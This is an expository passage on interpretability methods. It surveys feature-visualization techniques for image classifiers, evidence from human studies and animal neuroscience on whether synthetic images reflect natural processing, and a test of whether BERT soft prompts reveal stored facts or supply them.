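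Smoothing priors favour images in which neighbouring pixels are similar. Some penalize the difference between neighbouring pixels, and others blur the image slightly at every step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties and produced clearer images than earlier work had. Smoothing removes static, but Fel and colleagues point out that it also removes real fine structure, including edges. A blurred visualization therefore can't show that a unit responds to fine mesh.

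A gentler version smooths each step of the search rather than the image itself. *Feature Visualization* describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and makes the coarse ones easier to adjust during the search. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient points toward it over many steps.

Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale work differently. Before each step, the program moves the picture by a few pixels or turns it by a few degrees, so the search has to find something that activates the unit on average over all these versions:

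x\* = argmax E[ a(τ(x)) ]

where τ is a random transformation and E is the average. Patterns that depend on an exact alignment with the pixel grid disappear. The prior adds an assumption that the unit doesn't care about small movements, and if some unit does respond only to a line in one exact position, this method will hide that.

These transformations also greatly reduce activation. On one vision transformer, Fel and colleagues measured an average class score of 12.4 for images optimized as waves without transformations and 3.2 with them. The lower-scoring images were closer to real photographs and are the ones people prefer to look at.

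Fel and colleagues may overstate the problem when they say that this combination fails on modern networks however many transformations one uses. Zhu and Cangelosi used waves with shifts, scaling and rotation on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. In all four, they report red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly", though the transformer's pictures were more diffuse and had no clear outlines.

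### Learned generators and fixed frequencies

Even smooth visualizations tend to lack overall structure. An image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of shiny green skin but no whole pepper. The network may have learned only the skin, or it may have learned the whole vegetable. In the second case, the skin may dominate because a search that changes pixels one by one can add more skin more easily than it can form a whole pepper.

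One way to get whole objects is to let a second network do the drawing. This generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and training has taught it to make pictures that look like photographs. The search then adjusts the code and leaves the pixels to the generator:

h\* = argmax [ a(G(h)) − R(h) ]

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues found that this produced the most natural colours and structures of the methods they compared. But it doesn't settle the question about the pepper. A generator trained on photographs has learned to draw whole objects, so it might draw a whole pepper for a unit that only responds to green skin. The generator in the survey was more closely connected to the network under study, since it was trained to reconstruct pictures from CaffeNet's internal activations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a prior may favour one network over others.

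Fel and colleagues wanted realistic pictures without a generator. Their method, MACO, also describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their averages over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

φ\* = argmax E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)))) ]

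Here r is the fixed magnitudes, φ is the phases, and F⁻¹ is the operation that adds the waves up into an image. The total amount of fine detail is fixed, so the search can no longer add more. Two transformations, random cropping and added noise, are enough.

MACO imposes the same balance of coarse and fine detail on every image, whether the unit responds to smooth sky or to gravel. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization may have to depart from the magnitudes of natural images to reveal some of what a network uses, including the spurious features an auditor would most like to find. They also say that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation.

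### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for a new image whose distribution of activations in the network's earlier layers is similar to that of real reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. The references for a class are 50 random training photographs of that class, and those for a hidden unit are the patches of training photographs that activate it most.

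The comparison works channel by channel, where a channel is one detector applied at every position in the image. Suppose a channel produces 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 at four positions in the synthetic image, and the reference values, sorted and averaged, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. Each synthetic value is matched to the reference value of the same rank, so the targets are 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The search reduces the average squared difference, here 0.0075. This difference depends on how many high values there are, regardless of where they occur. An image with twenty dog faces gives a face channel too many high values, so the search discourages the repetition common in older visualizations.

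Matching everything in the references would bring back the problem of grass in dog photographs. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its estimated contribution to the chosen unit, which it gets by tracing the unit's activation backwards through the network. In one example, a background channel was active alongside a unit for animal ears, and this weighting removed the background.

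Görgün and colleagues evaluated class images by feeding them to the network they were made for and to CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with descriptions. The table shows the results for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer. DeepInversion is an earlier method that raises the class score while matching simpler activation statistics.

| Images | ResNet50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives it (ResNet50 images) | ViT-L-16 gives the intended class | CLIP gives it (ViT-L-16 images) |
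|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |
| Waves with transformations | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |

CLIP recognized VITAL's images for ViT-L-16 more often than real photographs, perhaps because they are more typical of their class than many photographs. Görgün and colleagues also measured the distance between the synthesized images and photographs in ResNet50's later activations. The distance was 59 for VITAL and 361 for MACO, but VITAL optimizes nearly the same quantity. DeepInversion's distance was even lower, at 36, although CLIP recognized far fewer of its images.

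MACO's low scores here seem inconsistent with its developers' tests, in which other classifiers assigned the intended class to between 82 and 97 percent of the images it produced for a related ResNet. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, so a method's ranking may depend heavily on its settings.

On 90 hidden units of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images with the 50 real images that activated each unit most. A score of 0.5 would mean that a synthetic image activates the unit more than one of those real images half the time. VITAL scored 0.56 and MACO 0.26. Against this demanding standard, VITAL's images were about level with the real ones, while MACO's usually activated the unit less, even though they were made by maximizing its activation.

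People also found VITAL's images easier to interpret in two studies, with 58 and 42 participants. The method still had trouble with complicated objects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners, and some of its animals had unrealistic anatomy.

### The unit or the prior

VITAL scores well, but by default its class images don't depend on the weights of the class unit. It leaves out the weighting by contribution unless the user asks for it, so the references are just photographs with the right label, and the matching takes place in layers before the output. If someone scrambled ResNet50's final layer so that its "pineapple" output responded to something else, VITAL would still produce the same picture of a pineapple.

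When Görgün and colleagues applied the weighting to classes, the picture for "agaric", a mushroom, lost much of its content, and they concluded that the network classifies it by its cap and the colour of its spores. They describe a trade-off between making a picture understandable to people and making it faithful to the network's reasoning. The default picture, which shows a whole mushroom, is easier to understand but less faithful.

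This is an unusually clear case of the main objection to image priors, which is that a recognizable picture may show the prior and not the model. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues raise this objection to priors in general in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), and Nguyen and colleagues concede in their 2019 survey that stronger priors are more likely to mislead people. Researchers can test in several ways whether a picture shows the prior.

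The researcher can also replace the trained weights with random ones and run the search again with the same prior. If a dog still appears, it came from the prior. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, an undated Stanford web page, reports an early comparison of this kind, in which trained units gave more meaningful pictures than randomized ones. Randomizing only the weights that lead into the chosen unit is a sharper test because the rest of the network stays the same. Failing to produce a picture is less informative, because a randomized network may need a different step size.

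The survey reports a test in which researchers swapped the colour channels of every ImageNet picture and trained CaffeNet on the result. They then visualized its units with a generator trained on normal photographs. The images came out in the swapped colours, so the generator could reproduce colours the network had learned even though they differed from those in its own training data. The test covers only colour, and the generator might still impose normal shapes.

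If a feature appears in images synthesized for the same unit under several unrelated priors, it is more likely to come from the network. Shiny green skin appears in pepper images made with quite different priors, which is decent evidence that CaffeNet's pepper unit responds to it. The appearance of a whole pepper depends much more on the generator.

Görgün and colleagues ran a version of this test by adding 20 pictures from other classes to VITAL's references. CLIP then recognized 47 percent of the resulting images, down from 67 percent, while ResNet50's own accuracy on them stayed at 99.9 percent. The prior visibly changed the pictures, but the network still gave them the intended class, so we can't use its classifications to decide which of two pictures is the better explanation.

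A synthesized image can be informative because it lacks something the prior could easily have supplied. The survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning system write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches but no birds, which suggested that the system could mention a bird without seeing one. The researchers confirmed this by editing the bird out of a real photograph and finding that the system still described one.

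### Changing the classifier instead

There is another way to get recognizable pictures, which is to train a different classifier. Ordinary training reduces the average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the error after the worst small change δ to each image:

θ\* = argmin E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the error, θ the weights, and ε the largest change allowed. The network must give the right answer even on inputs that a search has altered to mislead it, so it can't rely on patterns that a faint change would reverse.

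Engstrom and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-50, one ordinarily and one robustly, and ran gradient ascent on units in the last layer before the output, with no penalty or smoothing. With the ordinary network, the image often stayed much like the starting image or turned into abstract patterns. With the robust network, recognizable features such as stripes emerged. A given unit produced the same feature from different starting images, including noise, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

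A second experiment helps explain the difference. It started from one photograph and searched for changes that would give it the same last-layer activations as an unrelated photograph. In the ordinary network this was easy, and the altered picture still looked like the original. In the robust network, only large changes produced a close match, and the result came to resemble the second photograph.

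In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same property to generate pictures of whole classes. They kept a small prior by starting each search from a random image with the average colours and pixel correlations of its class, and by staying within a set distance of that image. On one standard measure of image quality, the results scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. On another measure, where lower is better, they scored 36 to BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues sensibly explain the mismatch by noting that the first measure gives higher scores to images that a classifier labels confidently, which is what their search optimizes. The robust classifier was only 45 percent accurate.

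Methods other than adversarial training can also produce this effect. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) reports that networks made robust by smoothing their predictions gave class-like images, while the same search on an ordinary network gave nothing that resembled the class.

The two ResNet-50s had the same architecture and went through the same search, so neither gradient ascent nor the architecture can be the whole cause of the noise in the ordinary classifier's image. Much of it must come from what ordinary training did to the weights. The noise therefore shows patterns to which that classifier is sensitive. The comparison with the robust network doesn't show whether those patterns also affect the classifier's response to photographs.

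A robust network's clean pictures don't explain the ordinary network, because they describe a different set of weights, which usually classifies photographs less accurately. The pictures also still depend on a prior. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior, because people choose which changes the network must ignore, and they choose changes that people ignore too. But this prior has altered the network under study, so what it adds to the picture is also true of the model. Such pictures can even reveal flaws in the network. Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras, searched for images that would change the answer, and found that some of the classifiers relied on the background instead of the animals.

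## Testing synthetic images against natural ones

If a synthetic image shows what a unit responds to in photographs, it should activate much the same earlier units as photographs that strongly activate the unit. Someone who has studied the image should also be able to predict which new photographs will activate the unit. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on GoogLeNet (called Inception-V1 in many papers), the classifier with the fur unit.

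### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, followed class visualizations through the 138 layers and sub-layers of GoogLeNet. They chose output units because it is clear what each should respond to, such as cats for the "cat" output. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and left out any photograph that the network misclassified.

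For each pair of images, they took all the activations in a layer and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. Suppose four units respond to a photograph with 5, 2, 0 and 1, and to a visualization with 900, 40, 3 and 10. The visualization activates all four far more strongly, but the order is the same, so the correlation is 1. A correlation near 0 means the order for one image doesn't help predict the order for the other.

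A raw correlation is hard to judge, because even two photographs of cats differ a good deal and even a cat and a pizza have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used photographs to set the scale:

score = (V − D) / (S − D)

V is the average correlation between photographs of a class and visualizations of it, S is the average for pairs of photographs of the same class, and D is the average for pairs of photographs of different classes. If S were 0.30, D were 0.20 and V were 0.21, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means the visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means the visualizations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

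Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the average score was close to 0. In those layers, the activations from cat photographs were about as similar to those from cat visualizations as to those from pictures of flowers or pizza. The score rose in the last third, but this is weaker evidence of similar processing than it seems. The search maximizes an output that depends directly on the last layers, so it has to activate some of the right units there, even if the earlier layers process the visualization differently from a photograph.

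A low score in the earliest layers would matter little, since a useful picture of a cat might have odd colours and edges. It matters more in the middle layers, because if the network recognizes cats partly by their paws, a good cat visualization should activate the units that respond to paws. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualizations "do not explain how neural networks process natural images".

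A reviewer objected that any unusual picture would fail this check, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs. One contains new pictures of the ImageNet classes, on which ordinary classifiers lose 10 to 15 points of accuracy. The other, NINCO, contains only things outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of thing in each set still resembled one another much more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. So an ordinary change of subject or source doesn't produce scores this low. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the visualizations may fail because they are much farther from natural data than NINCO is. The failure would still matter, because a claim about how a network normally processes images is a claim about natural data.

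A better objection is that the check is sensitive to position. It compares every value in a layer (802,816 in the largest), including each detector's responses at many places in the picture. Photographers tend to put a cat near the middle, while a visualization may contain a dozen scattered pieces of cat, which could activate the right detectors in the wrong places and so lower the correlation. Geirhos and colleagues got the same result with two other measures of similarity, but those also compare activations place by place. Averaging each detector's response over the whole picture before comparing would show how much of the mismatch is due to position.

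The result also comes from a single synthesis method, ten classes and one network that was already old in 2024. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. Most people use feature visualization on hidden units, which have no labels. A researcher could adapt the check by replacing the photographs of one class with those that activate a hidden unit most, but these may have little in common. For example, the photographs for GoogLeNet's fur unit included both dogs and a spoon.

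### What a pass would establish

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, because a misleading visualization can pass it. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualization of a realistic cow on grass would activate the earlier layers as the photographs do, so it would get a high score, but it would lead people to mistake the unit for a cow detector.

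Strongly activating photographs would also pass, because they are photographs, but they don't reveal exactly which part of the picture matters. The check also becomes less informative if a synthesis method optimizes something close to what the check measures, as Görgün and colleagues' VITAL does by matching activations to those of photographs. A high score therefore removes only one reason to distrust a synthetic image. To show that the grass is the cause, a researcher has to change the grass in real photographs without changing the cow.

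Geirhos and colleagues also prove that someone who controls a network can build it so that its visualizations are unrelated to how it processes photographs. This makes the method unsafe for auditing a developer who wants to hide something about the network.

They suggest continuing to use feature visualization, but to find hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside real examples. They also ask anyone who proposes a new method to run the layer check on it.

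Later work still uses the method in roughly this exploratory way. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that researchers associate with a concept such as "boat". To see what a direction v represents, it synthesizes an image x whose activations f(x) point the same way:

x\* = argmax f(x) · v / ‖f(x)‖

The search also applied random transformations to suppress fine-grained artefacts. The paper describes the results as challenging to interpret but reports exaggerated features closely related to the intended concepts. It also reports that vectors trained on different amounts of data gave noticeably consistent images. This consistency is good evidence that the search and the vectors are stable, but weaker evidence about photographs, because the search could produce the same unnatural pattern every time.

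### Two functions with the same extremes

A better synthesis method could in principle do better on the layer check. Geirhos and colleagues also prove a result that applies to all methods that find the input with the highest activation, however natural that input looks.

Picture a straight path from the image that activates a unit least to the image that activates it most. Let x be the fraction of the path covered, so x runs from 0 to 1. Two possible units have the activations

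f(x) = x  and  g(x) = x²⁰

Both f and g are 0 at the start and 1 at the end, so a perfect search would return the same two images with the same two activations for both units. A researcher could not tell from these results which unit they had. At x = 0.9, however, f is 0.9 and g is only about 0.12. The gap is widest near x = 0.85, at about 0.81.

The general theorem supposes that a person knows four things about a unit: the input that activates it most, the input that activates it least, and both activations. The person may use any rule at all to turn these into predictions for other inputs. One very lazy rule is always to guess the midpoint between the lowest and the highest activation, which can never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any unit there is another with the same extremes, and on some input the rule's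 prediction for that other unit will be wrong by

at least (f_max − f_min) / 2

The proof uses two piecewise linear functions. The first stays at the minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs, then climbs to the maximum. The second starts climbing at once and reaches the maximum by the halfway point. The functions differ by the full range at that point, so any single prediction is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Neural networks can represent piecewise linear functions exactly, so the result holds for networks too.

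A second theorem covers the much easier question of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The extremes can't guarantee a right answer to this either, even if we know that the function always rises or that it curves only upwards. The functions f and g above satisfy both conditions.

If the activation is a linear function of a single number, two points determine it completely. A limit on how fast the activation can change may also be enough to bound the activations of nearby images. For example, if activations range from 0 to 1 and can't change by more than 2 per unit of distance, every image within 0.1 of an image whose activation is 1 must have an activation of at least 0.8. This guarantee is nearly useless for an ordinary classifier, because a barely visible change to a picture can greatly alter its activations. It is stronger for the robust networks that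 adversarial training produces. Geirhos and colleagues found that the activations of synthetic images and photographs were closer together in a robust ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one, and that for some units a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the synthetic image.

### Whether the worst case matters for a trained network

People visualize units shaped by training, not units drawn from the set of all possible functions, and perhaps training almost never produces one like g. Geirhos and colleagues do include a class of trained networks in their theorem, but they count a network as "trained" if it would be the best possible fit to some set of data, and that data can be invented for the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training on ImageNet produces misleading units.

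They acknowledge this, but argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so it would be odd if training could never produce anything like them. Working out how often it does would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data, and they leave that as an open problem.

The theorem also sets a stricter standard than a claim about normal processing needs. It requires predictions on every input, including static, while someone who wants to know about photographs can accept a rule that fails on static. It applies equally to real examples. Geirhos and colleagues explain that two functions can share their five or ten strongest examples and still behave quite differently on nearby inputs. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images. Photographs have the advantage of being the kind of input the question is about, and a researcher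 can look at weak and moderate examples as well as the strongest.

The theorem shows that inferring what a unit detects from the image that activates it most requires some additional fact about the unit. Visualizations may still be informative in practice, but only measurements on trained units can show whether they are.

If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should find units with simple behaviour easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues found a little evidence for this. They took 84 GoogLeNet units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could predict activations from visualizations. Starting from photographs that already activated each unit strongly, they ran the search and recorded how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. People had predicted activations somewhat better for units whose gradient turned less in the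 first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). The relation was weaker over the whole search, and another measure of straightness showed no relation. They call the evidence very preliminary, which seems right.

### Asking people to predict activations

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well synthetic images help people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that strongly activated a given channel of GoogLeNet. In some trials they also saw reference images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, that activated the channel very strongly or very weakly. In other trials the reference images were ImageNet photographs, and in others there were none.

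Without reference images, the ten participants did little better than chance. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner.

A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the result and tested several variations. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 65 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for photographs. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. In the first experiment, people did only slightly better on channels that Olah and Schubert had picked out as especially easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. That matters because papers often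 illustrate the method with their best examples.

The 82 percent result is evidence in favour of visualizations. It is far above chance, and it is an average over actual units in a trained network, which the theorem can't provide. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the result doesn't contradict the theorem, since a viewer's guesses may suit the units in one network and fail on others with the same extremes. They add that nobody can yet tell in advance which units those are.

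The task was easy because one of the two photographs came from the top of the channel's range and the other from the bottom. A participant who could tell those apart might still fail on photographs from the middle of the range, where most lie. The task may also have favoured the natural references, because they came from the same dataset as the photographs to be judged. If the references all showed dogs on grass, a participant could pick the new picture of a dog on grass without knowing whether the channel responded to the dog or to the grass, a distinction that synthetic images are supposed to make clearer.

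Reviewers and audiences raised points like this, so the same group designed a second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each partly covered by a square, and had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. A computer had tried every position of the square and chosen the two that reduced the activation most and least. Grass and dog now appeared in the same picture, so knowing that they tend to occur together did not help.

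The study recruited 323 people online and showed each person only one kind of reference image. It tested synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch.

| Reference images | Choosing the strongly activating photograph | Choosing the copy that keeps more activation |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 68% |
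| Photographs and synthetic images together | – | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred outside one patch | – | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Photographs no longer had an advantage over synthetic images, as one would expect if part of their earlier advantage came from things that merely occur together. But synthetic images had no advantage either, even though this task should have suited them best. There were no statistically significant differences among the four kinds of reference image, and only the group without reference images did clearly worse.

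Even that group scored 60 percent, since people could guess that covering the main object would matter. Zimmermann and two colleagues tested this strategy by marking the most prominent object in each picture and always choosing the copy whose square covered less of it. This was right about 63 percent of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. After seeing nine reference images, participants did only three to five percentage points better than these simple rules.

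Low effort doesn't seem to explain the scores, since the two lead researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only one to six points. The squares may partly explain the scores. Each was 90 pixels wide, too big to cover an eye without covering much of the face. In some pictures, the two positions changed the activation by similar amounts, and people did better when the difference was larger. A finer intervention might therefore reveal an advantage for synthetic images that this experiment could not detect.

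Both studies used GoogLeNet and a method from 2017. Newer image priors produce pictures that people recognize more easily, but someone can recognize a picture of an ambulance and still not know which part of the ambulance a unit responds to. To show progress in identifying that part, a new method would have to outperform photographs on a task like the one with the squares.

### Synthetic images shown to animals

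The best evidence for synthetic images comes from neuroscience. Biologists can't calculate the gradient of a living neuron's response, because nobody knows the strengths of all the connections behind it. Instead, they usually train an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses, optimize an image on that network, and show the image to the animal.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues did this with mice. On the first day they showed each of five awake mice about 5,000 photographs, for half a second each, and recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. This is the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight they trained a network to predict the recordings and used gradient ascent to synthesize an image for each of 150 neurons. On the following days they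 showed these images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

The synthetic images had sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, whereas the textbook stimulus for this area is a patch of soft parallel stripes. In one mouse, 131 of the 150 neurons responded more to their synthetic image than to the best possible striped patch. This difference was statistically significant for 93 neurons, while two responded significantly more to the stripes.

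Walker and Sinz also compared the synthetic images with photographs. For each neuron, they searched 5,000 new photographs, matched to the synthetic image in size, position and contrast, for the one that should excite it most. The synthetic image excited 114 of the 150 neurons more than the photograph did, significantly so for 52. The photograph excited 11 neurons significantly more, and the other 87 showed no clear difference.

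MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* describes a similar experiment from the same year, in which Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo studied V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway. They matched the units of an object-recognition network to recorded neurons, then used the network to produce images that resembled no natural object. On average, these images made the target neurons about 40 percent more active than natural images did. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) describes a public dataset from experiments of this type, with recordings from three macaques that saw each image between 31 and 51 times. The 640 "natural" images were grey-scale renderings of objects such as chairs, faces and fruit, pasted onto unrelated photographs. They are less varied than the word "natural" suggests, which makes it easier for synthetic images to exceed the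 response to them.

### Why the animal makes a difference

A very high activation at the end of gradient ascent on GoogLeNet shows only that the search worked, because the search raised that same activation. In the mouse experiment, the search raised the output of an artificial unit, and the researchers then measured a living neuron that had played no part in the search. If the image had worked by exploiting a quirk in the artificial network's weights, such as Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs, there would have been no reason to expect the neuron to respond.

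Walker and Sinz warn that networks don't necessarily make good predictions outside the kind of data they trained on, so predictions from synthetic images need experimental confirmation. In the V4 experiment, according to MIT News, the model was nearly 90 percent accurate in predicting responses to natural images but only about 54 percent accurate for synthetic ones. Despite this lower accuracy, the search still found synthetic images that worked.

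The recordings confirm that the artificial network is a good model of the neuron, even for some unnatural images. They show only that a certain image excites the neuron strongly, not whether that image also reflects what the neuron does in everyday vision. To find out, neuroscientists have to compare the image with natural ones, just as interpretability researchers do. Walker and Sinz found that the best of their 5,000 photographs looked strikingly like the synthetic images, which suggests that the patterns are common in natural scenes.

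A larger study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026), supports this, with a qualification. For each neuron, the researchers synthesized 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85 percent of the best image's predicted activation. When shown to the mice, these sets reached an average of 75 percent of the best image's activation across 500 neurons. The researchers also ran more than 41 million pieces of natural images through the model. Only 0.006 percent reached the 85 percent mark, but those looked much like the synthetic images. At that rate, a set of 5,000 would contain an average of 0.3 such pieces, so the photographs in the 2019 comparison may have done worse than the synthetic images partly because the set was small.

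One of the controls would be easy to copy for artificial networks. For each neuron, the researchers changed the best image in random directions to make control images exactly as far from it, pixel by pixel, as the synthesized ones. They also collected natural patches that were close to the best image. Both kinds excited the neurons much less than the 20 synthesized images did, so closeness to the best image alone can't explain why the synthesized images worked. They varied in ways that had little effect on the neuron's response. Many neurons required a fixed pattern in one part of their receptive field, while almost any piece of a certain texture worked in the other part. Someone looking at a few photographs that strongly excited the neuron could easily have missed this.

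These neurons respond to only a small patch of the visual field, so natural matches are easier to find than they would be for a unit that responds to whole scenes. Further along the visual pathway the choice of prior matters more, as Wang and Ponce (2026) found in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*. They showed macaques pictures from an image generator, each for a tenth of a second, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the pictures to make a neuron fire more. Every session ran two such searches side by side, one with a generator that makes abstract textures and the other with BigGAN, which makes realistic objects.

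| Area | Searches that raised firing, texture generator | Searches that raised firing, object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (first cortical area) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (middle) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT (later) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

For one recording site in PIT, the search with the first generator produced a brown curved surface, and the search with the second produced a bird on grass. The site fired about equally for both images, and both contained a curved edge, which in the bird was the line of its neck. Someone who had seen only the bird might have reported that the site detects birds. Wang and Ponce found a modest general tendency for a site's two images to be similar in this way. They mapped which parts of each image best predicted a site's firing, and the maps from a site's two searches had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with almost 0 for maps from different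 sites.

This experiment has no separate model, so it is closer to gradient ascent on a classifier than the mouse experiments are. The same neuron guided the search and supplied the final response, so its high firing rate proves little by itself. Comparing two searches with different priors is more informative. Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on artificial networks and found that the texture generator produced higher activations in every layer, even the output layer, which classifies objects. PIT neurons showed no such preference on average. Success with synthetic images in monkeys is therefore weak grounds for trusting them in a classifier, because monkey neurons and classifiers respond differently to the kind of image that a search tends to produce.

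A classifier can process millions of photographs, far more than an animal can view in a day. Its responses to photographs that had no role in the search for synthetic images provide an independent measurement. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) uses models of macaque neurons to synthesize the images predicted to excite and suppress each neuron most, and separately ranks more than a million natural images by their predicted response. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023) targets regions of the human brain. It chooses the 40 most promising photographs for a region from 72,000 candidates and synthesizes other images.

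For a classifier, a researcher could use the visualization alone to write down which photographs should activate the unit, then rank a large collection by actual activation. The test should include photographs from the middle of the ranking, because two functions can agree at both ends and differ in between. If the unit also responds to photographs the researcher did not predict, the description is incomplete. The description is wrong if the unit does not respond to the predicted photographs, even if the synthetic image still produces the highest activation. The collection has to be varied, because a narrow set of real examples can also mislead, as researchers have found with language models.

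## Checking whether a soft prompt reveals knowledge or supplies it

A synthesized image raises the activation of one unit, whereas a soft prompt can make a language model write whole paragraphs. Those paragraphs look the same whether the information in them came from the model's weights, as the stored-knowledge claim requires, or was encoded in the prompt vectors during optimization.

### Training vectors while the weights stay fixed

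Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, give a simple version of the training for BERT, an early Google language model that fills in a blank in a sentence. To ask where people were born, they build an input from a person's name, m trainable vectors and a blank:

name, v₁, v₂, …, vₘ, blank

The search looks for the vectors that minimize

L = −(1/|D|) · Σ log P(o | s, v₁, …, vₘ)

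D is a set of training facts, each with a subject s (such as Dante) and a correct answer o (such as Florence). P is the probability that BERT gives the correct answer. Each training step runs some of the facts through the model, computes the slope of L with respect to every number in the vectors, and adjusts the vectors slightly to lower L. Training other soft prompts works in much the same way, often with whole passages in place of one-word answers.

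Even though the weights never change, a soft prompt may supply a fact that they don't contain. Researchers had credited the weights with any fact the model produced when they used LAMA, a benchmark with up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth. With one handwritten sentence per relation, BERT gave the right answer for 31.1 percent of the facts. Researchers took this as the minimum share that BERT knew, since a better prompt might bring out more. A search over real tokens raised the figure to 42.2 percent, and the trained vectors of Zhong and colleagues raised it to 48.6 percent.

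### Facts from a network with random weights

None of the test facts appeared in the training set, but the vectors could still have supplied some of them. Zhong and colleagues found that training facts can help a little in guessing test facts, because facts of one kind follow patterns. In their data, the answer to "which continent?" is Antarctica 72 percent of the time, and the answer to "which native language?" is French 60 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each relation got 17.3 percent of the test facts right. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name got 24.6 percent. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

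To find out whether soft prompts exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and trained prompts for the resulting network. This network had never been trained on text, so it couldn't contain any facts. With the prompts, it still answered 19.9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 50.8 percent for the pretrained BERT. Nearly all of the 19.9 percent came from prompts that made the network give the most common answer every time.

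The search over real tokens produced no correct answers on the random network, perhaps only because that network is harder to optimize for. Real tokens can carry this sort of information too. On the real BERT, the same kind of search found a string of words that produced the answer "bishop" for every person whose position the benchmark asked about. Adding the word "a" to a handwritten prompt for the same relation raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5 to 50.9 percent.

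The difference between 50.8 and 19.9 doesn't measure how many facts BERT stores, because some of the answers that a random network can produce may also be in BERT's weights, and the vectors may be able to do more in a trained network than in a random one. Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the benchmark into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if the simple classifier could predict it, or if a partly or fully randomized BERT could do so after ordinary training on the same training facts. They called the rest hard.

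| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sentence | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Real tokens found by a search | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Trained vectors | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

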